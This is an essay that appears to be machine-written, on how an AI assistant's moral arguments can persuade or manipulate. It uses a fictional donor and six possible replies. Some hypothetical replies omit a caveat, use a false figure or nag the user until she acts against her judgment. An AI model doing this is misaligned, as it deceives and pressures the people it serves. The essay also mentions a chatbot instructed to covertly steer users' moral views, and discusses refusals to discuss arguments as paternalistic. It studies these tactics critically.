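# Rational persuasion and manipulation when an AI presents moral arguments

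## What counts as persuading and what counts as manipulating

Rational persuasion is trying to change someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can weigh and reject. Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable, though philosophers disagree about its exact definition. The distinction matters in medicine, for example, where most ethicists hold that a patient who agrees to an operation because a doctor manipulated them has not given valid consent, as the philosopher Robert Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). It also matters for AI systems, because people ask them moral questions and the answers can change what people value. In the experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a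 chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while also steering users. The chatbot was to push a user's rating of an immoral event up if it was below 5 on a nine-point scale and down if it was above 5, without stating the direction.

### Dana's question and six replies

Suppose a user named Dana asks an AI assistant whether she ought to give a tenth of her $55,000 annual salary, or $5,500, to global health charities. The assistant keeps a memory of earlier conversations, in which Dana said more than once that a child's life matters equally wherever the child lives.

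Dana is fictional but the costs are not. GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors, gives estimates in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* that run from $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. Dana's gift would therefore save about one life a year through nets, or about one and a half through supplements. The assistant could send any of these replies:

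- Reply A sets out the main considerations on both sides: what the gift would probably achieve, what Dana would give up, what else she might do with the money, and how rough the estimates are.
- Reply B gives one sound argument for giving. The assistant picks it because it rests on Dana's belief that every child's life matters equally. The reply mentions that the estimates are rough and invites her to object.
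- Reply C is reply B without the sentence about the estimates. The assistant leaves that sentence out so that Dana will agree.
- Reply D is reply A with the same figures in different words. Where A tells Dana that her gift would save about one life a year, D tells her that by keeping the money she would allow about one death a year.
- Reply E is reply B with a photograph and the story of one child.
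- Reply F is an unsound argument, which the assistant uses because it works best on Dana. It runs: a $10 net saves a life, so $5,500 would save 550 lives a year, so she ought to give.

Reply C leaves out a sentence that a careful donor would want to read. GiveWell (2017) describes many of its own estimates as "extremely rough". The estimates depend on limited data, informed guesses and value judgments, such as how much averting a death is worth compared with raising someone's income, and GiveWell accepts that donors may disagree about these. Reply F's premise resembles a claim made by a real charity, Nothing But Nets, whose literature mentioned that a $10 net can save a life. GiveWell quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's answer that most children who receive a net would have survived without it. By GiveWell's own figure for nets, reply F overstates the effect of Dana's gift by a factor of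 550.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

A reply can change what Dana does without manipulating her, so the difference between persuasion and manipulation has to lie in how the reply influences her. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as the ability to get people to do what they would not otherwise do, and *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) points out that both rational persuasion and physical force fit this definition.

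Manipulation is easier to distinguish from coercion than from persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation cites one account in which a coercer uses incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. An assistant would be coercing Dana if it locked her out of her bank account until she donated, but none of the six replies does anything like that.

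Manipulation is harder to define than persuasion. Noggle's entry begins with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and turns to other tactics. He charms her, exaggerates the advantages of his plan, nags, sulks, makes her feel guilty, or makes her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation. Defining manipulation as any influence other than persuasion and coercion would include far too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify, but hardly anyone would call this manipulation. Narrower definitions miss some of Irving's tactics or other familiar cases, since defining manipulation as trickery leaves out open nagging and defining it as pressure leaves out quiet misdirection. Some philosophers have concluded that no strict definition will cover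 every case.

An accurate reply can still be manipulative. Noggle observes that even purely informational influence might manipulate through the choice of what to present, so replies B and C deserve attention even though neither contains a false sentence.

Writers on AI define these terms in other ways, and the choice of definition affects which replies count as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion that compromises a person's reasoning, and reserves "rational persuasion" for influence with transparent goals and evidence that survives the person's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". In reply B, Dana can read the whole argument and test every step, but nobody has told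 her that the assistant picked it with her beliefs in mind. Whether she is fully aware of the influence depends on whether awareness covers only the argument or also the reason for choosing it. In the usual philosophical sense, rational persuasion and manipulation exclude each other, so anyone who calls reply B rational persuasion has to show that it doesn't manipulate her.

Noggle distinguishes psychological manipulation, which acts on a person's mind, from situational manipulation, which changes their situation. An example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow involves both. A man whom a psychiatric clinic has refused to admit threatens to climb a water tower, and the police bring him back and ask the clinic to take him in for the night. He manipulated the police psychologically by changing what they believed, and the clinic's admitting officer situationally by making refusal impractical. All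 six replies act on Dana's mind and leave her situation unchanged, so only psychological manipulation is at issue.

Several of the replies are also described as having a purpose, in that the assistant leaves something out *so that* Dana will agree. Whether an AI system has purposes at all is an open question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes several responses to it. One is to drop the requirement that manipulators intend anything, and another is to keep it and conclude that software never manipulates. Intermediate proposals hold that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with designers who took too little care. In Dana's case, "so that" need only mean that something in the system's instructions or training selects the reply for its likely effect on her agreement. Reply C can meet that description whether or not the assistant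 has a mind.

### Two questions about manipulation

Noggle distinguishes the identification question, whether a reply manipulates Dana, from the evaluation question, whether and why it is wrong to send it. People easily confuse the two because the word "manipulation" already carries blame. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would answer both questions together, but it couldn't help us find out whether reply C is wrong, because we would have to know that before applying the word. The philosopher Allen Wood argues for defining such terms by objective facts about a situation, facts that can then give reasons for condemning it, and most philosophers share his preference.

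Answers to the evaluation question differ in how strongly they condemn manipulation. Few philosophers think it is wrong whatever the consequences. Noggle's counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb. A more moderate view is that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is always a moral reason against it, but other moral reasons can outweigh that one. If reply C manipulates Dana, on this view the life her gift saves might justify sending it, but an honest reply that worked equally well would still have been better. A weaker view is that manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong. It is presumed wrong, but some situations, such as misdirection in a game, cancel the presumption entirely and leave no moral reason to prefer an honest method.

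However, good results do not settle the identification question of whether an influence is manipulative. People who agree that a nudge (a subtle, non-coercive prompt towards a better choice) benefits its target still disagree about whether it is manipulative. In Dana's case, the people who stand to gain most from a manipulative reply are children whose lives are at stake, so it is tempting to let their need determine whether we call the reply manipulative.

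### A strong reason to give and an obligation to give

An argument is valid if its premises could not be true while its conclusion was false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. Reply F is also unsound because it has a false premise. But an unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so refuting reply F does not show that Dana should keep her money.

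Reply B's argument looks like this:

1. If, on the best available estimate, a person can save a life anywhere in the world with money she can spare, she has a strong reason to give that money.
2. On the best available estimate, Dana can save about one life a year with $5,500 that she can spare.
3. So Dana has a strong reason to give $5,500 a year.

Both premises are true by stipulation. Step 1 is a moral claim, and Dana is likely to accept it because she believes children's lives are equally important.

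The conclusion states only a *pro tanto* reason, which is a real reason for an act but one that other reasons may outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. The humor is a reason to tell it, the embarrassment is a reason not to, and what one ought to do depends on how the two compare. Dana asked whether she *ought* to give, all things considered, not just whether she had a reason to.

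It takes more than one argument to get from a reason for giving to an obligation to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* discusses a standard principle on which an option is permissible just when the reasons for no alternative outweigh the reasons for it, and obligatory when it is the only permissible option. Dana could keep the money, give two per cent, save now and give later, or support a clinic in her own town. Giving a tenth is obligatory only if the reasons for each of these are outweighed by the reasons for some other option. Stephen White objects that the principle demands too much, because under it people must justify every purchase for themselves against the suffering of the world's poorest. Two people could therefore agree with every line of reply B and still disagree about what Dana ought to do.

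This also shows that a sound argument can mislead. Without the sentence about rough estimates, both premises in reply C are still true and the conclusion still follows, so its argument is as sound as reply B's. But the omission can distort how much weight Dana gives the reason when she returns to the question she asked.

### Corrected preferences and manipulated ones

Suppose Dana wanted to keep her whole salary before she asked an assistant for advice, and wants to give away a tenth of it afterwards. A month later she asks the same assistant to plan her budget. Should the plan follow her old preference or her new one?

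An assistant that serves whatever the user currently wants would act on Dana's later wish, regardless of how she came to have it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot separate systems that respect human agency from systems that gain compliance "by shaping what humans come to want". An assistant could send reply F, change Dana's mind, carry out her new wish exactly and fully meet the standard.

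A common remedy is to serve informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she had the relevant information. The assistant's next step then depends on whether it persuaded or manipulated Dana. If a moral argument counts as information, the change in Dana is a correction, and the budget should include the gift. If the reply manipulated her, the assistant should discount the change, because her new wish is no evidence of what she would want if informed. This doesn't rule out the gift, since she might still come to want it without being manipulated.

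*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar problem in a setting where nobody is trying to persuade anyone. The researchers asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. The researchers want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore those caused by tiredness or wandering attention. Dana's question is full of trade-offs, so her answer might have shifted within the month without any influence from the assistant. The assistant's influence is another possible cause, and the study's distinction does not by itself settle whether a change prompted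 by a moral argument is legitimate.

Richard Brandt's theory of rational desire suggests that much of a moral argument does not count as information. *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* (Sennett) explains that Brandt asked whether a desire would survive repeated, vivid exposure to relevant facts and logic. He excluded anything else that might bring in values, including a speaker's prestige, evaluative language and artificially induced feelings. By this test, GiveWell's figures count as information, but the claim that every child's life matters equally does not. A defender of reply B could answer that Dana already held this value and that the reply only used logic to show her what follows from it. That is plausible, but it would not cover an argument that asked Dana to adopt a value she had never held.

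Sennett objects more generally that Brandt's test covers only how a desire responds to the facts, not whether that response is appropriate. A compulsive eater who knows the dangers and still craves food has a rational desire by Brandt's definition. Likewise, we can't conclude that the argument should have moved Dana just because it did and the effect lasted.

Four views of legitimate influence are attempts to close this gap. On the first, which has roots in Kant, offering Dana moral reasons respects her as a rational agent, while manipulating her treats her as a thing to operate. Joseph Raz and Jason Hanna, among others, connect manipulation with damage to how a person reasons and decides. Claudia Mills, Moti Gorin and Michael Klenk argue that an influencer manipulates by being indifferent to whether the influence gives the person good reasons. On the fourth view, a reply is legitimate if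 Dana would still accept its influence after learning how and why the assistant used it and taking time to think.

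## The view that offering moral reasons respects a person

Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. We can still make use of people, as a passenger uses a taxi driver who agrees to take him home for a fare. Kant rules out treatment that the other person could not possibly agree to. His example is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. Even a generous lender cannot consent to this, because if he knew the borrower's plan, he would either refuse or give the money away rather than lend it.

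Reply C has the same structure. The assistant leaves out the sentence about rough estimates so that Dana will agree to give. She cannot consent to that omission, because explaining it to her would reveal that the estimates are rough. Reply C could fail the test even if she were later delighted with her gift, because the test is whether she is in a position to accept or refuse the treatment.

Most influence on people's moral views involves no false promise, but the philosopher Thomas Hill draws a broader duty from Kant's discussion of respect. He says we should try to reason with other people instead of manipulating them by non-rational techniques. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, the philosopher Colin Marshall cites a passage where Kant forbids us to dismiss a person's errors as absurdities and tells us to look for the truth in their judgment. Marshall calls the attitude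 behind this "rationality respect". People who have it offer each other sincere reasons, point out each other's mistakes, and are open to learning from each other, so a sincere lecture isn't enough.

### Declining to argue as an insult

Daniel Galley (2026), in his doctoral dissertation *The Ethics of Persuasion*, asks what this kind of respect implies about whether to argue with someone at all. Galley uses "persuasion" to mean rational persuasion, which aims to change what someone believes and not just what they do. For example, explaining to a neighbour why recycling matters fails if they recycle only to please the person explaining, whereas a threat succeeds as long as they recycle. Rational persuasion treats the other person as a "user of reasons", a phrase Galley takes from the philosopher Regina Rini.

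If offering reasons shows respect, withholding them may show a lack of it. In Galley's main example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner and talks to a waitress named Rebecca. She is five months pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David is worried about the child and has the evidence ready for his lecture, but he says nothing because he has decided that Rebecca can't weigh evidence on this subject and that arguing with her would be pointless.

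Galley argues that David treats Rebecca paternalistically. On this account, A treats B paternalistically when:

1. A distrusts B's capacity to engage sufficiently with A's arguments or reasons;
2. A therefore avoids trying to persuade B;
3. A does this because A assumes that A's own judgment of B's competence in moral matters is superior.

Galley draws on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin to argue that silence can be paternalistic, even though paternalists usually interfere. Shiffrin imagines someone refusing to help with another person's carpentry project because that person depends on others too much and ought to learn independence. Explaining this and persuading the person to work alone would be fine. Simply refusing for the same reason is paternalistic, because it puts one person's judgment in place of another's on a matter that is the other's to decide. David does the same without refusing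 anything, since Rebecca never learns that there was an argument to hear.

One might object that persuasion is just as distrustful, and more insulting because the other person notices. Galley answers by distinguishing distrust of someone's will from distrust of their judgment. When a family confronts Tim about his drinking, they show that they don't trust him to look after himself, but also that they expect him to recognise the problem once they describe it. They would not bother if they thought he couldn't. Persuasion requires a little distrust, since there is no point in arguing with someone you already think is right. David owes it to Rebecca to treat her belief as a mistake that evidence might correct, rather than as proof that she can't reason about vaccines.

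### When an assistant withholds a moral argument

Suppose that instead of sending Dana any of the six replies, the assistant tells her that giving is a personal matter and that it cannot discuss the arguments. If the company that built it wrote this policy because it thinks users can't weigh moral arguments sensibly, the policy meets Galley's three conditions and fails to respect Dana, even though it is meant to protect her. In one way this is worse than what David did, because the company distrusts everyone before they have said anything, while David distrusted one person on one subject after hearing what she believed.

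The company might have other motives, though. Galley describes Simon, who is confident that his government ought to act on climate change but knows the subject mostly from overhearing friends and family. If he doesn't try to persuade his friend Natalia because he doubts his ability to present the evidence, he doesn't wrong her. A company that keeps its assistant out of moral arguments because the assistant argues badly is in the same position. So, it seems, is a company that worries about one system pushing millions of people in the same direction, since its concern is the speaker's power and not the listener's competence. Galley also excuses people who stay silent because they think two worldviews are irreconcilable, or because the listener is busy, as Rebecca would be if David found her with six tables of football fans to serve.

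So the same refusal can be respectful or insulting depending on why someone wrote it into the assistant's instructions, and Dana can't tell what the reason was. But David overlooked that a cautious company can let its assistant share the arguments without trying to persuade anyone. Reply A gives Dana the main arguments on both sides and presses her towards neither. By Galley's definition this isn't persuasion, because the assistant isn't trying to change her mind, but it still trusts her with the reasons a persuader would have used.

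### Whether giving reasons can be paternalistic

Philosophers have often treated reasoning with someone as the respectful alternative to paternalism. Cholbi (2016) notes that John Stuart Mill suggests this view in some of his remarks, where he rules out compulsion and control but permits people to reason, persuade and entreat. George Tsai argued against this view in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014).

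In Tsai's central example, Claire has a month to choose between offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, wants her to choose law and doubts that she will consider everything she ought to. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, the labour market outlook and testimonials about how each profession treats women. He makes his purpose plain, and he isn't open to Claire persuading him that he is wrong.

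Tsai argues that even if all of Peter's information is accurate and relevant, he treats Claire paternalistically because of three things he does. He acts because he doesn't trust her to gather and weigh evidence in a way that serves her well-being. He conveys that distrust to her, partly by starting so early. And he intrudes on her thinking, so that she can't work through the reasons independently. Claire can still choose philosophy, but she has lost the chance to settle for herself what sort of life she wants to lead, so her decision may be less fully her own.

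Galley replies that each of these conditions comes in degrees. Everyone has limited time and attention, so Peter could respectfully suspect that Claire had missed one useful article. He could hedge, acknowledge that the decision is hers, and listen to her answer. He would still be giving her reasons to choose law, but most of the paternalism would be gone. This is a good defence of persuasion in general, but it concedes a lot to Tsai, who needs only some cases in which someone is paternalistic in giving good reasons. Galley and Tsai disagree about whether to blame persuasion itself or Peter's way of doing it. That disagreement matters less to anyone designing an assistant than knowing what Peter did wrong.

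Unlike Claire, Dana asked for advice. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) describe Bertha, who has just discovered that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, has good reasons for one of the options and immediately offers them, uninvited. Mitchell and Douglas think that Alice may lack the standing to do this. Advice should wait until the person has asked for it, or has at least had a chance to think. Advice given after a firm decision can be even more disrespectful, because it implies that the person has chosen badly. By this standard, the assistant may answer Dana's question. It would have much less standing to raise the gift again a month later if she had decided against it and wanted only a budget.

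*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai's paper, gives the person's wishes a still larger role. It accepts that reasoning with people can be disrespectful, but argues that the wrong lies in acting against their will. If that is correct, Dana's request removes most of the objection.

It may not remove all of it. Marshall allows that rational consent to persuasion by any means, given with full understanding of what might follow, may make even rhetorical tricks permissible. But people seldom have that understanding. Marshall imagines someone sitting at a public booth and inviting passers-by to change their mind about the moon landings. A skilled arguer who argued this person out of their whole worldview, ignoring signs that the experience was devastating, would still be insensitive, because the person had agreed to an argument without realising that they might lose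 something they valued. Dana asked about a tenth of her salary, but the principle in reply B isn't limited to a tenth. A considerate assistant would tell her that if she can spare another $5,500 after the first, the principle gives her a strong reason to give that too.

Dana's case also differs from Claire's in whose good is at stake. Tsai's argument concerns a person's own good, but the people who would gain most from Dana's gift are children she will never meet. If paternalism had to aim at the target's welfare, an assistant arguing for the gift couldn't be paternalistic. Bondy (2024) argues that rational persuasion, if it is paternalistic at all, is paternalistic because it interferes with a person's inquiry for the sake of that inquiry. On Shiffrin's wider account, the offence is taking over something within another person's control, whether or not for their benefit, as when a colleague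 at a talk interrupts a questioner to put his point better. Galley adds that forming a moral judgment is within a person's control in the same way. Tsai's objection could then apply to Dana's case, although her having asked still counts in the assistant's favour.

### Agreeing without understanding

Terry Price raises a different worry in *Leadership and the Ethics of Influence* (2020), which Galley discusses at length. A persuader wants the listener to accept a particular conclusion, whereas a teacher may only want students to think a question through. Price fears that persuasion can therefore lead the listener to defer to the persuader, accepting the conclusion because of who offered it without weighing the reasons.

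Deference is often sensible, as when a lost driver believes a petrol station attendant about the way back to the main road. Galley finds it more troubling when the belief helps to make someone who they are. Jillian, a university student, believes that she should go to medical school only because her father believes it. Galley calls Jillian's evidence opaque, a term from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, because it suggests that something is true without showing why. If examiners ask students to prove a proposition in a maths test, that is opaque evidence that the proposition is true, because examiners rarely ask for proofs of falsehoods. A proof would be transparent evidence. Dana can reasonably defer to GiveWell about what it costs to save a life, but she still needs to see for herself why that cost gives her a reason to give.

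Galley answers Price with two versions of a story about Agnes, who wants her daughter Olivia to believe that eating animal products is always wrong.

- **Blunt deference.** Agnes gives Olivia a large amount of scientific evidence. She doubts that Olivia will understand why it supports giving up animal products entirely instead of just eating fewer, and she doesn't much care, as long as Olivia ends up sharing her belief.
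- **Subtle deference.** Agnes wants Olivia to understand the reasons and is willing to explain them, but she won't listen to any counter-argument.

According to Galley, Agnes isn't persuading in the blunt version, because a persuader by definition expects the listener to appreciate how the reasons support the conclusion. In the subtle version, she is persuading, and she leaves Olivia free to use her own reason. Her fault there is what Galley calls an "authoritative air", since she treats Olivia as fit to receive reasons but not to give any.

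Galley's reply to Price depends heavily on a definition. Price is concerned with what happens to the listener, and Galley answers by describing what the persuader intends. Galley accepts that Olivia might defer anyway, and would be worse off for it, but calls this inadvertent and doesn't blame Agnes. That seems fair when one mother is advising one daughter. It is a weaker excuse for a company whose assistant answers moral questions from many people, because the company could find out how often users adopt conclusions they can't explain, and could then hardly call their deference inadvertent.

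### An assistant with an answer to everything

Suppose the assistant sends reply B and Dana accepts its invitation to object. She says that the estimates are rough, and the assistant points out that even if saving a life cost three times as much, her gift would save one every three years. She says that she has her own future to think about, and the assistant drafts a savings plan that leaves room for the gift. She says that charity begins at home, and it asks why distance should matter to someone with her beliefs. After ten objections she has none left and agrees to give.

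This isn't blunt deference, since the assistant explained every step. It doesn't fit subtle deference either, because Agnes refuses to hear objections and the assistant welcomes them. But Dana may have agreed because she ran out of things to say, without seeing what was wrong with any of her objections. If so, she was persuaded by the fact that the assistant always had an answer, which is opaque evidence. An equally fluent assistant arguing for keeping the money might also have out-argued her ten times.

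Galley's idea of an authoritative air can cover this case if we ask whether an objection can change the assistant's conclusion, not just whether it gets a reply. Suppose Dana mentions an unemployed brother who depends on her for rent. An assistant that took her reasons seriously would admit that this weakens the case for giving the full $5,500. One with instructions to secure the gift would treat the brother as another obstacle to get around. The two might behave identically until Dana mentioned him. A developer could tell them apart by giving each one good and bad objections and checking whether the good ones change its conclusion more. An assistant that gave way to every objection would also fail this test, because it would be humouring Dana instead of considering what she said.

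Marshall's rationality respect requires being open to learning from the other person, as well as being responsive within one conversation. An AI system may have no moral beliefs to revise, and what it concedes to Dana may make no difference to what it tells the next user. In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids*, Robin McKenna proposes treating AI as a technology of persuasion and the people who deploy it as the persuaders. On that proposal, the company that deploys the AI ought to be open to Dana's reasons, but it isn't taking part in the conversation. Dana therefore can't argue with it there, as Claire could with Peter even though he wouldn't listen.

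An AI may still be able to persuade people respectfully. A book of moral philosophy can't learn from its readers, and nobody thinks its author insults them by publishing it. But an assistant that asks Dana for objections and appears to consider them leads her to expect a real exchange, which a book doesn't do. Respect then seems to require either that good objections can change the assistant's conclusion or that it tells her plainly which parts of its answer are fixed. If its instructions fix the conclusion itself, it shouldn't invite her to object.

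### What the view implies for the six replies

Reply F clearly fails, because Dana cannot consent to a false figure, just as the lender could not consent to a false promise. Reply C also fails, although it meets the conditions that Mitchell and Douglas treat as sufficient for rational persuasion: the speaker changes someone's mind only by giving real reasons, the listener changes it because of those reasons, and the speaker intends all this. Everything reply C tells Dana is a real reason. But Mitchell and Douglas add that a speaker who strategically omits relevant points may still mislead and disrespect an audience, and the Kantian objection is to this kind of omission.

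Reply A is best because it gives Dana the reasons and leaves the decision to her. It could still repeat one of Peter's mistakes by overwhelming her with forty considerations as soon as she asks.

Whether replies D and E offer Dana a reason depends on why the assistant chose them. Saying that she would "allow" a death by keeping her money is a moral claim, which she can dispute. If the assistant chose the wording to put that claim to her, it offered her a reason, but if it did so because people recoil from the mention of death, it was managing her reaction. Reply E includes a photograph, and Galley follows Rini in accepting that pictures can present reasons when both sides understand them as evidence.

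Reply B is the difficult one because it starts from what Dana already believes. Galley is suspicious of "pandering", which means appealing to a listener's existing values and concerns, as when someone promotes vegetarianism by showing how meat affects something the listener cares about. Galley thinks this works around a supposed defect in the person's judgment, and so exploits her reasoning instead of promoting it. That seems too harsh on reply B. Dana's belief about children is a premise of the argument and bears directly on what she ought to do, and Marshall counts pointing out the implications of reasons that someone already accepts as a form of persuasion. The complaint would fit better if the assistant had covertly used her wish to be admired by her friends. Marshall compares using personal motives in this way to pulling a puppet's strings. On the respect view, reply B is acceptable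 if the assistant would take Dana's objections into account, but she can't tell from the reply whether it would.

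## The view that manipulation damages a person's reasoning

The respect view depends on the attitude behind a reply, which Dana can't observe. Other philosophers focus instead on her reasoning and hold that a reply manipulates her if it influences her by means other than reasoning, or if it makes her reason badly.

### Influence that bypasses reason

On the simplest version of this view, manipulators get people to act without deliberating. If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, a "Drink Coke" message too brief to notice would make an audience go and buy a Coke. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle treats this as a clear case of manipulation, though he thinks popular accounts wildly exaggerate the power of such techniques.

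Hardly any ordinary manipulation works like this. When Irving charms Tonya, nags her or makes her feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do before she gives in. Even reply F wouldn't count, because Dana has to follow its arithmetic before it can influence her.

A less demanding version requires only that the person doesn't notice the influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". This covers misdirection, gaslighting and wording that sways people without their realising it. Reply C would count as manipulation, since Dana can't see that a sentence is missing, and reply D probably would too. Reply B is borderline, because Dana could easily find out why the assistant chose its argument only if it would tell her when asked.

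But people often know that someone is manipulating them, since nagging and guilt trips are hard to overlook. Radim Belohrad suggests that manipulators hide their intentions, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him. Yet a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone isn't hiding any intention. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions, but the teenager couldn't do that either and doesn't need to.

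If secrecy isn't essential, perhaps manipulation is any influence that works by non-rational means. Joseph Raz writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", and nagging can do that whether or not the target notices. But much ordinary moral conversation also relies on non-rational influence. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine being on the receiving end of an action, and counts on how that feels. Graphic warnings about smoking can move smokers who already know every fact in them. Few people would call either manipulative.

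One could answer that feelings are sometimes rational, and that only appeals to irrational feelings are manipulative. But then we need to know which appeals to feeling are irrational, and that is close to what we wanted to learn from the definition.

### Making a person's reasoning worse

Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, consists in intentionally using nonrational means that affect a person's deliberation "for the worse". On this view, appealing to the Golden Rule is not manipulative, because imagining someone else's position usually helps people judge an action. A guilt trip is manipulative if it makes a small fault look large.

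This leaves open what a person's reasoning should be compared with. Before Dana asked her question, she may have had no idea what it costs to save a life. Reply C gave her a sound argument and a reasonable figure, so she is probably better placed to decide than before, even though reply B would have helped her more. If manipulation has to leave people reasoning worse overall than before, reply C doesn't manipulate her.

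Massimo Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, offers a better comparison, between a person's actual reasons for acting and her apparent reasons, which are the ones she seems to have given what she has seen and heard. A manipulator deliberately makes her apparent reasons differ from her actual ones. It doesn't matter how little Dana knew beforehand, because reply C makes her reason for giving look stronger than it is.

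Renzo also rejects the idea that manipulators bypass a person's reason. Someone who hits you on the head stops you from acting on your reasons, but doesn't manipulate you. Tom Sawyer does manipulate his friends when he pretends to enjoy painting his aunt's fence, because they think it over and decide for themselves that they want to paint it too. Manipulation depends on the victim's deliberation, and the harder she tries to do what she has reason to do, the more reliably she does something else. In later work that Noggle's entry discusses, Renzo says that manipulators turn a person's agency against itself, even when they mean well.

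On Renzo's account, a manipulator may also get someone to do the right thing for the wrong reasons. In his example, a person persuades a colleague to support an anti-discrimination policy, but the colleague supports it only to impress the boss. Reply F would likewise manipulate Dana even if she really ought to give the $5,500, since it would lead her to give because she thought she was saving 550 lives.

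Renzo uses three versions of one story to argue that a person can be badly misled without being manipulated. In the first, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, so she reasonably believes she must kill him. In the second, odd lighting creates an illusion that misleads her just as badly. In the third, Al warns her in good faith but happens to be wrong. Bianca reasons equally well each time, and she couldn't tell which case she was in. The philosopher Sarah Buss uses the similarity between manipulation and natural error to argue that manipulation doesn't take away a person's autonomy. Renzo grants this, but holds that Al wrongs Bianca by deliberately deceiving her, and that this wrong changes who ought to bear the consequences of her mistake.

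An assistant would therefore mislead Dana without manipulating her if it told her that a $10 net saves a life and did so because the claim was common in its training data. Reply F is different because the assistant uses the argument for its effect. Renzo thinks manipulators owe their victims a remedy, so someone who manipulates a person into buying needlessly expensive insurance owes them the extra cost. By the same reasoning, a company whose assistant used reply F to get the gift might owe Dana some of her money back.

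### Noggle's account of induced mistakes

Renzo's account needs some way of telling when reasoning has gone wrong. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, sets out a more detailed standard. He compares manipulation to adjusting a person's "psychological levers" and describes the settings that each lever ideally ought to have:

- Beliefs should be true.
- Attention should go to beliefs that are true and relevant to the matter at hand, and to no others.
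- Desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation, and should make things stand out only as much as their importance warrants.

Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a person further from these ideals than the person already is. The comparison is with the person's current state because nobody meets all the ideals. Dowding and Oprea (2024) complain in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* that many philosophical accounts of manipulation overlook how far real people fall short of ideal rationality. If Dana comes to the assistant tired and distracted, a reply doesn't manipulate her just by leaving her that way.

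Noggle's ideals explain why such different tactics all count as manipulation. Jack wants to spend the holidays with his own family, so he reminds his partner Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off. She already knows this is true, but he brings it up because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. A charity scam that hides how much of each donation goes to salaries is also manipulative, because it keeps a relevant fact out of the donor's mind. Reply C closely resembles the scam, although in Dana's case the money would reach the people it should.

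On this account, no method is manipulative in itself. In one of Noggle's examples, a speaker vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that the listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle considers this non-rational persuasion but not manipulation, because the speaker is trying to improve the listener's response. The same description would be manipulative if the speaker thought it would make the listener overrate the problem.

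#### How the later version explains pressure

Noggle's original account has more trouble explaining manipulation through pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. This looks like manipulation, but Mark needn't be trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, since she would be right to worry about him.

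In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle says that manipulation influences people by inducing a mistake. Trickery works by getting people to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. He argues that manipulative pressure works by inducing akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgment of what is best to do.

Suppose the assistant raises the gift at the end of every conversation about Dana's budget. After six weeks she gives the money to make it stop, while still believing that she ought to keep it. On Noggle's later account the assistant has manipulated her, because it has worn her down until she acts against her own judgment (akrasia). This is so even though it told her nothing false and she saw what it was doing. If she had calmly decided that some peace was worth paying $5,500 for, there would be no akrasia, and the account would count the case as manipulation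 only if she had made some other mistake.

This account may not cover Carola's lunch. She might reasonably judge that eating a bad meal is better than letting her husband hurt himself, and eat it without any weakness of will. Noggle could say that Mark is coercing her, or that she has misjudged how much his threat should count, but neither answer is obviously right. Shlomo Cohen, who thinks manipulation has no strict definition, doubts that manipulative pressure depends on weakness of will.

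Cohen also questions whether the badness of mistakes can explain why manipulation is bad. People often feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them, but they don't usually feel violated by an honest error that harmed them just as much. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong merely because of what it does to someone's deliberation. When it is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. These are objections to Noggle's answer to the evaluation question. His account could still be a good way of identifying manipulation even if it doesn't fully explain why people resent it.

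### Whose standard decides what is a mistake

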